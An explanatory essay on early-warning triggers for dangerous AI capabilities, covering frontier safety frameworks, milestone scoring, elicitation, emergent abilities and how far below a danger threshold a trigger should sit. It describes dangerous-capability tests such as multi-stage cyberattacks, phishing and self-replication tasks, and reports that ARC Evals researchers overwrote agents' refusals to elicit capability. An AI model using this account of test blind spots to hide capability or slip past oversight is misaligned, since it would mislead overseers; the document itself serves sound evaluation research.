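# Partial task progress as an early warning of dangerous AI capabilities

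## What is an early-warning trigger, and why is it set below full success?

An early-warning trigger is a test result that an AI developer intends to act on because it suggests that one of its models is nearing an ability that could contribute to severe harm. Developers set the trigger below the level of ability they fear. For instance, a model that completes most of a simulated cyberattack may set off a trigger even though it has never finished the attack.

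### Tests, thresholds and frameworks

Triggers depend on dangerous-capability tests, also called evaluations. These tests measure whether a model can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to severe harm, such as breaking into a protected network or producing a pathogen. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists the usual formats: multiple-choice questions, open questions graded by a person, tasks the model attempts itself using software tools, and trials in which people attempt a difficult task with the model's help.

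An impressive AI skill is not always dangerous. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from a Washington think tank, compares a harmful outcome to a gate and an attacker's money, skills and materials to a ladder. AI may add rungs to the ladder, and the danger depends on how many are still missing. For example, if a model explains uranium enrichment to someone who has no centrifuges, that person may still be about as far from a bomb as before.

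A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a developer judges that a model could contribute to severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. OpenAI has two such thresholds for cybersecurity, High and the more severe Critical. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

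Developers publish their thresholds in frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will test their most advanced models for severe risks and how they will respond to the results. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that twelve companies had a framework by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve defined capability thresholds. The frameworks began as voluntary promises in 2023, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and follow one.

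Many of the promises take an if-then form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives an example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, control how it deploys the model and monitor its use in real time.

### Why act before the threshold

A promise like that fails if, when the developer discovers that the condition has been met, it is too late to do what it promised. Safeguards take time to build. Testers also examine models only at intervals, and a model can improve a good deal between tests.

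With its first framework, Google DeepMind announced "early warning evaluations" that it would run often enough to have notice before a model reached a capability threshold (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). The gap between the trigger and the threshold is the safety buffer. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) calls the triggers "alert thresholds" and sets them "marginally earlier" than the capability thresholds, in case a model crosses a capability threshold before the next full assessment.

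Developers have expressed the buffer in months or in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more computing power. With either unit, the tests have to be informative both below the threshold and at it. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends testing at the critical level and within some margin of it, so that evaluators can follow a model's progress.

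Testers cannot wait for full success on some dangerous tasks, because it would be unethical to let anyone attempt them. For example, they cannot let an amateur try to build a bioweapon with a model's help. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests testing instead whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. Testers must then infer from the results whether the model would also help an amateur build the weapon.

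Another reason for a buffer is that tests often understate what a model can do. Scores depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, computing budget and repeated attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had to exploit buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. In the original test, the model exploited 5% of them. After a research project called Naptime built better supporting software around it, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The original result would have fallen well below a trigger set at, say, 50%.

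Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show that a model has a capability but can never show that it lacks one. They are sceptical of safety buffers for a related reason. A buffer works only if an easier skill appears long enough before the dangerous one for testers to notice it. The gap might be shorter than the interval between tests, or a single improvement in training might produce both skills at once. This is a strong argument against treating the absence of a warning as proof of safety, but a much weaker one against acting on a warning when it appears.

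### What a score of zero hides

How often a model finishes a long task is the simplest result to report, but it is close to useless for early warning until quite late.

Suppose testers invent a cyberattack with five stages: find a weak machine on a network, break into it, obtain an administrator's password, move to a second machine, and copy a protected file. Two models get ten attempts each. Model A fails at the first stage every time. Model B completes four stages in eight of its ten attempts but never copies the file. Both models have a full-success rate of zero.

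A developer who looked only at that rate would treat the two models alike. But Model B may lack just one skill that a better prompt, more computing power or the next round of training might supply, while Model A is probably much further away. The fifth stage could also be far harder than the other four, so Model B's record is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that B is nearly dangerous.

A model can also fail every attempt by chance. If it finishes a task one time in ten on average, it has about a 35% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, so zero successes in ten attempts doesn't mean that the model can't do the task.

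### Milestones, component tasks and proxy scores

The four stages Model B completed are milestones, which are checkable intermediate points in a long task. Google DeepMind recommends milestones in its paper because they capture gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail result would miss. They are fairly direct evidence of capability, because the model has to build on its own earlier work, including any mistakes. The only uncertainty left is whether it can complete the remaining stages.

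Testers can also set component tasks, which are shorter, separate exercises that each test one skill the full task needs. For example, they might log the model into a machine and ask it only to find the password. Component tasks take fewer resources to run, and testers can use them to see what a model could do at stage four even if it always gets stuck at stage two. But a model may pass all of them and still fail to put the pieces together. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with access to a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol is one component of the work, however, and in a trial with 153 people in a real laboratory, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether participants completed the multistage work.

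Component tasks can also make a model look safer than it is. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might narrowly fail every component but learn the missing skills during the full task from the material available to it.

Proxy scores are the least direct evidence. A proxy score is a result on a related benchmark that stands in for the dangerous task, like the multiple-choice exam on pathogens. Two developers, xAI and Magic, have based their thresholds mainly on benchmark scores. But a benchmark score may not reflect a model's ability to do the dangerous task. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but that benchmark tests whether a model can develop attacks from *known* vulnerabilities, while the Critical threshold concerns unknown ones. OpenAI also worried that material from the benchmark had leaked into the model's training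 data, so it built a new version from more recent vulnerabilities and had experts test the model on real, well-defended software. Such a check is much harder to arrange in biology. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines whether the tests of a 2025 model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, measure the actual risk.

Published triggers called "early warnings" are often based on component tasks or proxy scores. Some also use other evidence. Google, for example, allows its alert thresholds to draw on expert assessments and "other sources of information" along with test results. An early warning may therefore mean that a model got most of the way through an attack, solved a handful of separate exercises, or did well on an exam, so it is worth checking which.

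### "Reached a trigger", "cannot rule out" and "reached the threshold"

Developers make three different statements about models that come close to a threshold, and press coverage tends to run them together.

The mildest finding is that a model has reached a trigger, meaning that a result came in above a warning level the developer deliberately set below the danger threshold. This doesn't establish whether the model has reached the threshold itself. Google may even move the trigger in response, if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level.

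"We cannot rule out that the model has reached the threshold" means that the tests no longer show the model is below the threshold, but don't show that it has reached it either. Anthropic took this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. It described the step as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons of mass destruction.

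The third statement is that a model has reached the threshold. OpenAI went from the second statement to the third in less than four weeks with its model Astra. On 7 August 2026, it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after further tests, it said it believed Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so.

Working out how much notice a warning gave requires knowing which statement was made on which date, and news reports vary in how reliably they show this. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described Claude Opus 4 as "reaching ASL-3", then explained in the next sentence that Anthropic had not definitively determined whether the model required those protections. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) was more careful, reporting that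 the August assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified Astra as Critical.

### The 2023 ARC Evals pilot

ARC Evals, the group that later became METR, made an early attempt to measure how far models were from a dangerous ability. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) studied "autonomous replication and adaptation", which they defined as the ability of an AI system to earn money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines and change its approach when something fails.

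The researchers built four agents, each a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude with software that let it run commands on a computer, and gave each the same 12 tasks. The tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's login details with a phishing email (the student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the messages). All 12 were easier than replicating in the real world. The researchers were fairly confident that a system able to replicate would solve most or all of them, so an agent that failed most of them was probably still some way from being able to replicate. Choosing easier tasks follows the same reasoning as setting a safety buffer.

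The researchers also did some basic elicitation to find out what the agents could do rather than what they were willing to do. When an agent refused a step, a person replaced the refusal with a sentence in which the agent agreed to make a plan, then let it continue.

A person then graded each run as complete, partially complete or not complete. Of the 48 runs, the results table marks nine as complete, all on four of the simpler tasks, and three as partially complete. The grading was coarse. In the phishing task, one agent took more than a hundred actions, including researching its target, writing a personalised email and making a fake login page. But it had researched a different person with the same name, the page was unconvincing, and it got stuck in a loop while trying to sign up for web hosting. Another agent narrated the steps without doing any of them. The table credits neither agent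 with partial completion, so this real experiment has the same problem as the example of Model A and Model B.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their four agents were far from being able to replicate on their own, but they were much less sure how much safety margin this left. Unless developers also ran tests partway through training, the results gave no good assurance about the next generation of models, which the researchers imagined as having perhaps 100 times the effective compute. Training the existing models further might also produce much more competent agents, and the researchers knew of no evidence that results on tests like theirs improve smoothly as models grow. Two of the four agents failed to make a phone call. Three years later, OpenAI reported that Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that could run commands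 on the computer running the browser.

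## How is partial progress scored, and how well does it predict full success?

The ARC Evals graders could give only three marks. Testers who want a finer measure must decide what counts as progress, how much each piece is worth, which of several attempts to report and how much help to allow the model. Because of these decisions, two careful testers can report quite different progress for the same model on the same task.

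### Choosing and weighting milestones

Testers should fix the milestones before the model runs. Otherwise they could notice something the model did well in a failed attempt and call it a milestone. They also need a rule for what evidence earns credit. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent credit for a checkpoint only when the evidence appeared in the record of the run, for instance in a server's reply, and not just for trying the right command.

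Automatic graders make mistakes too. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on long chains of dependent requests to simulated web services. Its graders had already passed several automatic checks, but a reviewer who tried to fool them still found six ways to get a wrong answer accepted or a correct one rejected.

There is rarely one correct way to divide a task into stages. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining each stage by a condition that testers can check, not by a number of actions, and recalculating the results under several reasonable divisions. If a conclusion depends on how the task is divided, it isn't robust.

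The simplest score is the share of stages completed. Model B from the previous section completed four of five stages in most of its attempts, so each of those scores 80%. But a tester might decide that the stage it missed, copying the protected file, matters as much as the other four together, and give it a weight of 4 and the others 1 each. Those attempts would then score 4/8, or 50%, although Model B's behaviour hasn't changed.

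Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, use a weighted score of this kind. If subtask *i* has a weight *w*ᵢ and the agent earns a mark *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1 on it, the score for the task is:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The weights are equal by default, but the final goal gets more weight where the task needs it. Li and colleagues ran 17 models on 46 long computer tasks, for 782 runs in all. Only 50 runs passed, which required a score of at least 0.95, and 241 scored below 0.05. The other 491, or 62.8%, fell in between. Pass-or-fail grading would count those 491 as failures, the same as the 241 that made little or no progress.

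Ninety of the runs were near misses, with scores from 0.75 to 0.95. The model Kimi K2.6 passed nothing, but a tester watching for dangerous cyber skills would want to know that it had five near misses, including 0.89 on an exploit-writing task.

Across the 17 models, the rank correlation between average partial score and pass rate was 0.74, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the models in the same order. This is a fairly strong relationship, but it somewhat overstates how well partial progress tracks full success, because a passed task raises both numbers. The correlation also compares different models at one time. An early warning requires a model's partial score today to predict what its successor will complete, which is harder to establish.

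### Average run or best run

Testers usually run a model several times and must choose which result to report. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times on each of 467 tasks. When one success in five attempts counted as solving a task, the models' scores ranged only from 85.4% to 92.3%. When all five attempts had to succeed, scores ranged from 42.2% to 86.1%. The models differed much more in how reliably they solved the tasks than in whether they could solve them at all.

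A company buying an agent to process its invoices mainly needs it to be reliable. For dangerous capabilities, the agent's best run often matters more than its average, because an attacker can usually try again. The average is still informative because some failures set the attacker back, for example by alerting the defenders. It makes sense to report both scores along with the number of attempts, since the best of a hundred runs will tend to score higher than the best of five.

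The length of each attempt also affects the score. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports that raising the cap on an agent's computing budget changes its measured capability, and even how fast the best models seem to be improving. The milestone count from a run that hit its cap may therefore underestimate what the agent could do.

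### Head starts and hints: the 2024 milestone scheme

Component tasks are one way to test the stages a model never reaches. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two others in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024).

The milestone method divides a task into stages that the model must complete in a fixed order. Testers run the model several times on each stage, starting from a prepared state, as if it had already completed the earlier stages. They then multiply the stages' success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task.

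*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a result from "Implement paper", a task with four milestones. The task was one of a set on self-proliferation, the ability of a model to set itself up and gain resources without help. Phuong and colleagues ran Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra ten times from each milestone, and without guidance both models failed all forty runs. From these failures, the team estimated that the chance of either model completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700.

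The milestone method can support a much lower figure than ten failed attempts at the whole task could, because the model would have to pass four stages in a row and the small probabilities of passing each stage multiply.

The other proposal uses hints. When the model gets stuck, testers sample several possible next actions and list them from the most to the least probable according to the model. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that would make progress. The further down the expert has to go, the more help the model has had. Choosing option *i* gives the model log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits of information, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), so the first option counts as 1/2 and the third as 1/12.

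*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) found a serious flaw in this way of converting hints into a probability. The formula halves the estimated success rate at every step, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice, so a model that needed no help over ten steps would get an estimate of about 1 in 1,000. In the paper's experiments, the estimates had little correlation with the models' actual success rates and were consistently too low. Hints are still useful for finding out what is stopping a model, but I would not use this formula to convert them into a probability.

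### From single steps to full success

Suppose an agent must complete *n* steps in order, has the same chance *p* of completing each one, and stops at its first failure. To finish, it has to succeed *n* times in a row, so its chance of full success is pⁿ.

The average number of steps it completes takes one more line. It completes at least one step with probability *p*, at least two with probability p², and so on up to *n*. Adding these gives:

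average steps completed = p + p² + … + pⁿ = p(1 − pⁿ)/(1 − p)

If the agent's chance of full success in one attempt is *P*, it fails all *k* independent attempts with probability (1 − P)ᵏ. Its chance of succeeding at least once is therefore 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ.

One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps, so 32 is a realistic number of steps to try. The last row of the table describes an agent that is very good at 31 steps and very bad at one.

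| Chance of completing each step | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full success in one attempt | At least one full success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% | 99.9% |
| 0.99, but 0.05 at step 28 | 23.7 | 4% | 31% |

The first four rows show why partial progress can work as a warning. When *p* rises from 0.80 to 0.90, the average number of completed steps more than doubles, from 4.0 to 8.7. Testers who made ten attempts at each value of *p* and looked only at full success would probably see none at either value.

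But the same rows show that partial progress gives a later warning than it seems to. An agent that gets about a quarter of the way on average has a 29% chance of finishing at least once in ten attempts. An agent that averages half the steps already finishes about one attempt in five.

The formula for repeated attempts requires the success rate on the particular task, not an average over many tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest. Putting its average success rate of 35% into the formula gives an 88% chance of at least one success in five attempts. The correct figure for a randomly chosen task is 75%, because most tasks are hard and extra attempts on the easy ones add little.

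The formula can also underestimate the chance of full success, which is a more worrying error. It treats every attempt as a fresh start, but an attacker who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated the effect for a task with *k* milestones, each with a small success probability *p*, when the agent can make *B* tries at individual milestones. Its chance of finishing is roughly Bpᵏ if every failure sends it back to the start, but roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k! if it keeps its progress. The second probability grows much faster with *B*.

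They applied this to the forty failures on "Implement paper". On their assumptions, those failures are enough to conclude that the chance of full success stays at or below 1% for up to 185 tries if each failure wipes out all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the same conclusion holds for only 10 tries. So a tester who reports a low probability of success should say whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure.

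### The hardest step matters more than the average

The agents in the last two rows of the table complete almost the same number of steps on average, but the one averaging 23.3 finishes about half its attempts, while the one averaging 23.7 finishes one in 27. A trigger based on average steps would barely distinguish them and would rank the weaker agent slightly higher.

Suppose the next version of the weaker agent improves only at step 28, where its chance of success rises from 0.05 to 0.50. Its average rises from 23.7 steps to 25.4, which a tester might attribute to chance, but its rate of full success rises from 4% to 37%. When one step is much harder than the others, most of the remaining danger depends on that step, and the average reflects very little of the agent's progress on it.

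Testers can often tell the two agents apart by looking at where their attempts end. The agent with a 0.98 chance of success at every step fails at many different steps, and only about 1% of its attempts end at step 28, compared with 72% for the other agent. When so many attempts end at the same step, testers know which skill to examine, and they can start the agent at that step many times to measure its chance of success there directly.

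Real failures cluster in particular settings. On the 20-part tasks that Wan and colleagues considered free of grading doubts, 219 of 855 runs failed. In 169 of these failures, the agent put the system into the correct final state but reported a wrong or incomplete answer. Two of the nine simulated settings accounted for 167 of the 169. An average over all nine would make this weakness look more general than it was.

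The hard part of a task may also be combining its pieces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes an earlier result on planning trips under many constraints, such as budget and dates. GPT-4 produced a plan that met every constraint only 0.6% of the time, though it met individual constraints far more often. Later systems reached about 10% with stronger reasoning models and about 65% when researchers added outside programs to check the plans. GPT-4's score on individual constraints was a poor guide to what it could do by itself, but it hinted at what a better system built around a model might do.

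### When multiplying the steps gives the wrong answer

The pⁿ model assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, beyond allowing the agent to continue. Peng and colleagues treat it as a baseline, not as a description of how agents behave. Real success rates are sometimes higher and sometimes lower than pⁿ.

Wan and colleagues measured how often models completed each part of a 20-part task separately. Multiplying those rates predicted full success in 41.4% of runs, but the models actually succeeded in 74.4%. The gap is probably due in part to grading, since the long tasks did not require the agent to pass every check from the short ones. The other likely reason is that a model that understands the first few parts of a system tends to understand the later ones too, so failures are concentrated in some runs, while others have none.

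This matters for safety, because a tester who multiplied the separate rates would have thought the models much less capable than they were.

Starting an agent partway through a task can instead overstate its ability, because the prepared state lacks the problems the agent may have created in earlier steps. In Peng and colleagues' ChainSWE test, agents fix a series of bugs in the same software. They fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one began from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier changes. Of 663 later bugs they failed to fix in their own code, they fixed 318 when starting from correct code. On another software test, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or more on milestones from prepared states, while the best score for continuous work was 38%.

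Peng and colleagues suggest measuring the mismatch by comparing the predicted and actual rates of full success. If an agent passes each of four stages 80% of the time, multiplying these rates gives a predicted success rate of 41%. If it actually finishes only 10% of the time, something about the longer task is making it fail, and testers can investigate the cause. But the comparison works badly when full success is close to zero, which is when an early warning would be most useful. Testers would have to check their method on easier tasks that the model sometimes finishes, and hope that the result carries over to harder ones.

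### Late steps and unplanned routes

Later steps get little testing because few attempts reach them. With a 0.90 chance of success at each step, an agent reaches step 28 in only 6% of attempts, and there is a 55% chance that none of ten attempts gets there. The agent with the weak step 28 reaches step 29 in only about 4% of attempts. If that agent could not complete step 31, testers who always started from the beginning would probably not find out, and they would overestimate how much fixing step 28 would help.

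Shao and colleagues designed one task to test what an agent does after its preferred approach gives an ambiguous result twice. In 20 runs, no agent ever saw the second result, because the agents generally switched to another approach after the first. The task therefore measured nothing about that behaviour, and a final success rate would not have revealed this.

Even when testers reach the late steps, repeated failure is weaker evidence of inability than it seems. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses the standard rule of thumb that after *K* failures and no successes, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*K*, with 95% confidence, or 2.3% after 128 failures.

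Agents can also reach the goal without passing the milestones. Højmark and colleagues tested how much this matters on ten multi-step tasks. They chose tasks in which each part depended on the one before, which should have favoured the milestone method. They ran the agent 100 times on each whole task and 100 times on each milestone, then compared the method's estimate with the actual success rate.

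The method worked well when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order. The actual success rate then fell outside the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on one of the ten tasks. When they counted any run that produced the right final answer, the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. The agents were finding correct answers by routes the researchers hadn't listed.

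I find this error the most troubling for dangerous-capability testing, because an attacker can succeed by a route the testers didn't expect. If a model skips the planned exploit and finds a password in an old backup, it may miss several milestones and still copy the protected file. Testers can reduce the problem by always grading the final outcome separately and by reading the records of runs with odd scores, but they can't list every route in advance, and more complex tasks will usually have more routes.

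### When a newer model gets further but finishes less often

*Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao et al., August 2026) includes a good test of whether a milestone means the same thing for different models.

The main task tested whether agents could hold on to information and reuse it later. An agent had to explore a small simulated network, find a generated value, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value to get the final result. Seeing the value was the third of ten checkpoints.

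In the first 15 runs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded five times, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded every time. In nine of its ten failures, Flash had never seen the value it needed to reuse, so those failures don't show that it was bad at reusing information. Judging from the records, it missed the value because it kept trying to log in through SSH, a remote-login service, instead of looking at the web services.

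To test this explanation, the researchers generated 92 versions of the task and ran each one once with no message, once with a hint, and once with an irrelevant message of the same length. The hint identified only which services were web services and which was SSH. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before looking at the results.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the value, with the irrelevant message | 65.5% | 98.9% |
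| Saw the value, with the hint | 95.4% | 79.1% |
| Finished the task, with the irrelevant message | 64.4% | 44.0% |
| Finished the task, with the hint | 94.3% | 30.8% |
| Finished the task after seeing the value, all conditions | 97.6% | 36.1% |

The explanation fit the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hint raised the share of runs that reached the checkpoint by about 30 percentage points, and the model nearly always finished once it had seen the value. Based on this model alone, it would have been reasonable to use the third checkpoint as a proxy for full success.

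That would have failed with Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer model. It almost always saw the value without help, and the hint made it less likely to see it. After seeing the value, it completed the task only 36.1% of the time. With the irrelevant message, it reached the checkpoint far more often than the older model but completed the task less often. A trigger based on the checkpoint would have indicated a large advance while full success fell.

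Shao and colleagues do not identify what went wrong in the later steps. They deliberately kept the older model's settings, including a limit of 1,024 output tokens (short pieces of text) per response, and I suspect that limits like this could hold back some newer models. The comparison also covers only one artificial task and two models from one company, and the researchers treat it as descriptive, so it doesn't show that milestones usually mislead. It does show that testers need to recheck the link between a milestone and full success for each new model, and that they can't assume a hint that helps one model will get the best performance from another.

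### Do abilities jump, or does the scoring make them seem to?

Barnett and Thiergart worry that a dangerous skill could arrive too suddenly for a safety buffer to help. Their worry is part of an older dispute. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", skills that smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. Some seemed to appear suddenly, at model sizes nobody had predicted.

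*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) made the best-known objection, arguing that the jumps came from the researchers' choice of score. The table of 32 steps shows how this can happen. Although the chance of completing each step rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.98, the chance of full success stays near zero for a while and then shoots up to 52%. According to Quanta Magazine, when Schaeffer and his colleagues scored addition problems with credit for a partly correct sequence of digits, they found that larger models improved gradually and predictably.

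Switching to a finer measure may let a developer see some jumps in capability coming, but later work found others that still appear as jumps under the finer measure.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve sets of questions, the models improved steadily as their loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems, they did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Du and colleagues still found this turning point on the two exam sets when they used finer measures, including the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

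The models' scores climbed gradually after the turning point, so a tester who kept checking would have had some warning once improvement began, but would have learned nothing useful from the earlier scores.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also lists tasks where finer scores still show sudden jumps, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. It also questions how critics decide what counts as a jump. By one measure, a series of models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not qualify, because the total rise is only 8.5 times the median step and the cutoff is 100. A safety team would surely still want warning of the rise from 20% to 90%.

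Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offered an explanation that doesn't fully support either side. They trained hundreds of small models on addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the random parts of training, and tested them on longer sums than any they had trained on. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, with few in between. The probability of a model landing in the successful group rose fairly gradually with size. But anyone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump if one model landed in the unsuccessful group and the next larger one landed in the successful group.

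The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score. They found a similar split when they partly reset a small existing language model 80 times and retrained it on data that included some multiple-choice exam questions. One group of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. As with the agent that was weak at step 28, lacking one minor skill can hide whatever else a model knows.

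Training a leading model is too expensive for a developer to repeat hundreds of times to see the range of outcomes. This makes early warning difficult, because a model may fail a component task due to chance variation in training, and the next model may succeed without being much larger.

By late 2026, researchers had largely moved away from the view that scoring explains every sudden jump in performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once during training, although only in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of score accounts for some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in results on single examples and in models' internal workings. The review leaves open which changes in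 behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends several checks before researchers claim that an ability emerged suddenly. They should replace all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones where they can, separate easy tasks from hard ones, vary the prompts, and look for internal signs of progress that come before the visible jump. The same checks would help developers anticipate a dangerous ability. A finer score will reveal progress spread over many steps, but if the obstacle is a single step that the model either can or can't do, testers will need to find that step and test it directly.

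## How far below the danger level should a trigger sit?

Once testers can measure partial progress, the developer has to decide which score should trigger a warning. If that score is too close to the capability threshold, the warning comes too late to act on, but if it is too far below, the developer restricts models that were never close to dangerous.

### The parts of the buffer

A safety buffer has to cover the progress models make before the next test, the time it takes to prepare safeguards, the gains that better elicitation would bring, and errors in the test result.

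The time between tests and the time needed to prepare safeguards add together. Suppose a developer tests every three months and needs three months to prepare its safeguards. In the worst case, a model scores just below the trigger, the next test comes three months later, and the safeguards are ready three months after that. The trigger therefore has to sit at least six months of progress below the threshold. Running the tests also takes time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs and people have to check the runs for cheating.

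Elicitation and measurement error both change a model's measured capability by some factor. For example, if better prompts and tools would double what a model can do, an attacker who finds them has a model twice as capable as the developer measured.

Suppose the developer has *t* months to cover and capability doubles every *d* months. Let *E* be the factor by which better elicitation would raise the score, and *M* the allowance for measurement error. Then:

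trigger = threshold / (2^(t/d) × E × M)

### A worked example

The formula requires a scale on which doubling is meaningful. Testers often use the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, usually 50% or 80%. They measure length by the time a human expert needs, though the model is often several times faster.

Two testing bodies have estimated how fast this length is growing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time for cyber tasks of 8 months in a November 2025 estimate and 4.7 months in a February 2026 estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.6 months for METR's largely software tasks.

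Now suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous once it can complete cyber tasks that take an expert 40 hours. The developer has six months to cover and thinks better elicitation could double the model's horizon. It makes no allowance for measurement error yet. (Both the 40 hours and the doubling are invented for the example.)

| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Trigger as a share of the threshold | Trigger for a 40-hour threshold |
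|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 30% | 11.9 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 21% | 8.3 hours |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 3.2 times | 16% | 6.3 hours |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the trigger would sit at less than a third of the threshold. A trigger at 80% or 90% of the threshold would give only about two to eleven weeks' notice at these rates, and none if better elicitation doubled the score.

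The table also shows how the buffer shrinks if capability starts doubling faster and a developer doesn't update its estimate. Suppose it set the trigger at 11.9 hours, assuming an 8-month doubling time. If capability is really doubling every 4.7 months, the buffer lasts three and a half months instead of six. If it is doubling every 3.6 months, the buffer lasts 2.7 months. That is shorter than the gap between tests, so a model could pass both the trigger and the threshold before anyone tested again.

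### How far to trust the doubling times

The three rows don't form a single series. AISI's estimates come from narrow cyber tasks, such as reverse engineering a program or exploiting a website, at 80% reliability. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering and machine learning, with some cybersecurity, and its headline figure uses 50% reliability. So the drop from 4.7 to 3.6 months is not a further revision of AISI's estimate. When AISI compared the two sets of tasks at the same reliability, using METR's earlier results for models since late 2024, it got 4.2 months for METR's tasks, close to the 4.7 months for its own tasks.

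METR found exponential trends in other kinds of work too, but even where growth rates were similar, the length of task that models could manage differed. A developer that sets its threshold on cyber tasks and its trigger on software tasks therefore can't treat the hours as interchangeable.

Revisions have so far pointed to faster progress. METR's original data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and METR (2026) confirmed this in January with a larger set of tasks. AISI then lowered its own estimate from 8 months to 4.7. In May 2026 it reported that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends, but it could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

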